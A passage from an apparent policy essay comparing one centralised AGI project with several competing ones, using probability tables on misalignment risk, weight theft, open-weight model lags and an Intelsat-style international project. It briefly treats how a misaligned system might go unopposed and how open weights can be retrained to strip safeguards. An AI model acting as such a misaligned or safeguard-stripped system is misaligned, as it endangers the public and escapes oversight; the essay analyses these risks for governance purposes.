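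A single project might also be badly run. Another commenter argued that a project's progress depends on thousands of small decisions, from hiring to fixing failed training runs, and expected a single project to handle them less well than the best of several competitors would. Someone else feared that the US president would appoint a leader who ignored the dangers. With several projects, one poor appointment affects only part of the field, but with a single project, a government that takes safety seriously has to make only one project safe.

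### When regulation amounts to centralisation

Scher counts strict control over who may train which models as centralisation in itself. Whatever we call such control, a merger would combine the separate powers of stopping a training run and owning the resulting system.

In the example of the flawed method, the benefit came from one body being able to stop every attempt, which a regulator could do with five companies still in business. Davidson and Hadshar are concerned about who owns the strongest systems, and five licensed companies are better than one in that respect. A regulator could provide much of the safety benefit of a merger with less concentration of power, as long as it heard about warnings quickly and companies obeyed it.

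The discussion under Davidson and Hadshar's post also includes the reverse arrangement, in which one project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and more than five companies would adapt its models and sell access to them. This would limit the project's power, but every product would inherit any flaw in the shared model, and each company could add flaws of its own. A third proposal, which a commenter attributed to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is a coalition that trains several AGIs at the same time on separate computers. That would preserve some rival systems, though a common training method would still make their failures correlated.

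### Five projects with two successes

Whether five projects with two alignment successes are safer than one project with a two-in-five chance depends on the rule for combining the projects' outcomes. The table assumes that every project without a solution builds a misaligned system and that all projects are equally likely to finish first. In the last column, each project has an independent two-in-five chance of success, so two successes are no longer guaranteed.

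| Chance of catastrophe | One project, two-in-five chance | Five projects, exactly two succeed | Five projects, each with a two-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure is enough | 60% | 100% | 99% |
| The first system decides | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| More than half must be misaligned | 60% | 100% | 68% |
| One aligned system is enough | 60% | 0% | 8% |

Only the last rule favours five projects. Assuming exactly two successes also leaves out some of the risk. If each of the five had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, the average would still be two, but there would be an 8 per cent chance that none succeeded. If all five succeeded or failed together, every figure in the last column would be 60 per cent.

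However, the three unsuccessful projects might adopt the solution or agree to stop. Suppose each does so independently, with the same probability. If one failure is enough for catastrophe, that probability must exceed 74 per cent before five projects are safer than one. If catastrophe requires a misaligned majority, the probability needs to exceed only 16 per cent. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether companies would share a solution, which Scher doubted.

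It also assumes that a merger would leave the chance of success unchanged. A project that combined the best safety researchers from five companies might do better than two in five. If the first system decides the outcome, any improvement would make the single project the better choice. If one aligned system is enough, the single project would need a chance of success above 92 per cent to beat five independent attempts.

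### If the only project fails

The greatest drawback of a single project is that if its system turns out to be misaligned, no comparable system exists to oppose it. Governments and security firms could still resist, but only with older or weaker AI. How much this matters depends on how well rival systems could have contained the misaligned one. If the first powerful system would defeat all the others anyway, having several projects would add no protection.

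A single project could reduce this disadvantage by building several systems with different methods and using them to check one another, but it might have little reason to. In the debate over Davidson and Hadshar's post, one commenter blamed centralisation for slow progress in fusion energy. Supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, won most of the government funding for about half a century by arguing for one very large machine instead of many small experiments, and few people explored other designs. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics. If the first commenter is right, a single AI project might also put all its resources into one approach to alignment, and nobody outside would have tested another.

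Davidson and Hadshar prefer to keep several projects close together in capability. They suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that accounts for better algorithms. This would give competitors a stronger starting point for defence, but any of them could retrain the weights they bought, and each retraining would be another chance to produce a misaligned model.

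### Three targets for theft

A thief who steals a model's weights becomes a new frontier developer, possibly a careless one. Scher offered made-up numbers to illustrate why several projects might be easier to steal from. If hackers have a 50 per cent chance of stealing from one central project, three projects with different security measures would give them three such chances. Perhaps they would have to divide their effort, which might lower the chance for each project to 33 per cent. The chance of at least one theft would then be

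1 − 0.67³ = 70 per cent

compared with 50 per cent for the single project. To be as safe as the single project, each of the three would need to keep its own risk below about 21 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the three thefts are independent, which is doubtful here too. AI companies use many of the same chips, cloud services and software, so one undiscovered weakness might let hackers into all three projects. If the thefts always succeeded or failed together, and the chance of success stayed at 33 per cent, three projects would be safer than one. But hackers who could use the same weakness against all three would not need to divide their effort, so their chance would probably be closer to the original 50 per cent. Shared weaknesses could therefore remove most of the single project's advantage without reversing it.

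The single project might also attract stronger attacks. Davidson and Hadshar expect China to respond to its creation by attacking harder and sooner, before the project's defences are finished. A commenter objected that the value of stealing a model depends on what the model can do, so the better-protected single project should be safer at any given level of capability. Davidson and Hadshar's side answered that a government putting all its resources into one project would itself be a signal, apart from what the model can do.

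Another critic argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Hadshar replied that each project only needs to be secure enough. She expected that the US government could protect two to five projects at the fourth and perhaps the fifth level of a scale designed with state-backed hackers in mind. Hadshar also doubted that a merged project would be a smaller target, because three companies with 100 employees each might become one project with 1,000, and any employee could leak information.

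### What a western merger leaves outside

A western merger would not include China's developers. Suppose the West has five frontier developers and China has three, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of building a misaligned system. The chance that at least one does so is 34 per cent. Merging the western five into one developer with the same 5 per cent chance lowers the overall chance to 18.5 per cent. But if the merger makes the Chinese companies rush, and their chances of failure rise to 10 per cent each, the overall chance rises to 31 per cent. If they rise to just over 11 per cent each, the overall chance is the same as it was before the merger.

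A merger would also leave out everyone who downloads open-weight models. Closing or absorbing the American companies that release them would still leave the best one available, because by Raschka's measure the leading Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the leading American one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also reports that the US government debated banning open weights and decided against it.

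Estimates of how far open models trail the leaders vary with the test. Using broad indexes, Raschka puts the gap at 93 days and Epoch AI at an average of four months. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months.

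The gap is wider for at least one dangerous skill, hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American study of hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for top US models.

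These models can do harm even though they are behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards or change its aims. If 1,000 groups modified a model capable of grave harm, and each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of making it misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned version would be 63 per cent, whatever the leading project did.

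The followers' lag also limits how long a single project can stop. If the project has a four-month lead, ten two-week inspections would use up all of it. The followers might slow down too, since some learn from the leader's outputs, but a project that relied on this would be betting that they lack ideas of their own.

### An international project

A project with more member countries would leave fewer developers outside it. William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes one modelled on Intelsat, through which governments built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly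 on AGI, partly so that it can pause for a few months at a time during very rapid progress.

Several features address the fear of concentrated power. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. Every founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

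These protections do not necessarily mean fewer draws. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* counts choosing a company to build the AGI, deploying a model and releasing its weights as major decisions, but not starting a training run. The United States could therefore decide alone how often to train, within a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved. The project could also hire more than one company, and MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. That would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in return for more control over when to stop.

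Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations, and there would have to be checks that the model would not learn to automate AI research. Non-members that stayed below the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some models, while countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. China could join but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse. If China stayed out, its developers would remain a separate source of risk. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post thought there was a stronger case for merging American and Chinese projects than for merging American ones, since no government can regulate a race between the two countries. Davidson and Hadshar's side considered such a merger very unlikely.

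MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the paper, and now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also includes narrower plans. One would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and leave companies free to develop helpful ones, such as forecasting. Another would have the United States pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed an agreed threshold, while governments negotiated treaties. Both would reduce or delay some dangerous AI development without merging any companies.

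Intelsat's history suggests that even a successful international project may not go without rivals for long. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001. A comment on the paper suggests that admitting many countries to an AGI project would help limit competition, because members would have less reason to build frontier AI of their own and perhaps release it openly. But Intelsat had years before its first serious rivals appeared, while an AGI project would start with rivals only months behind.
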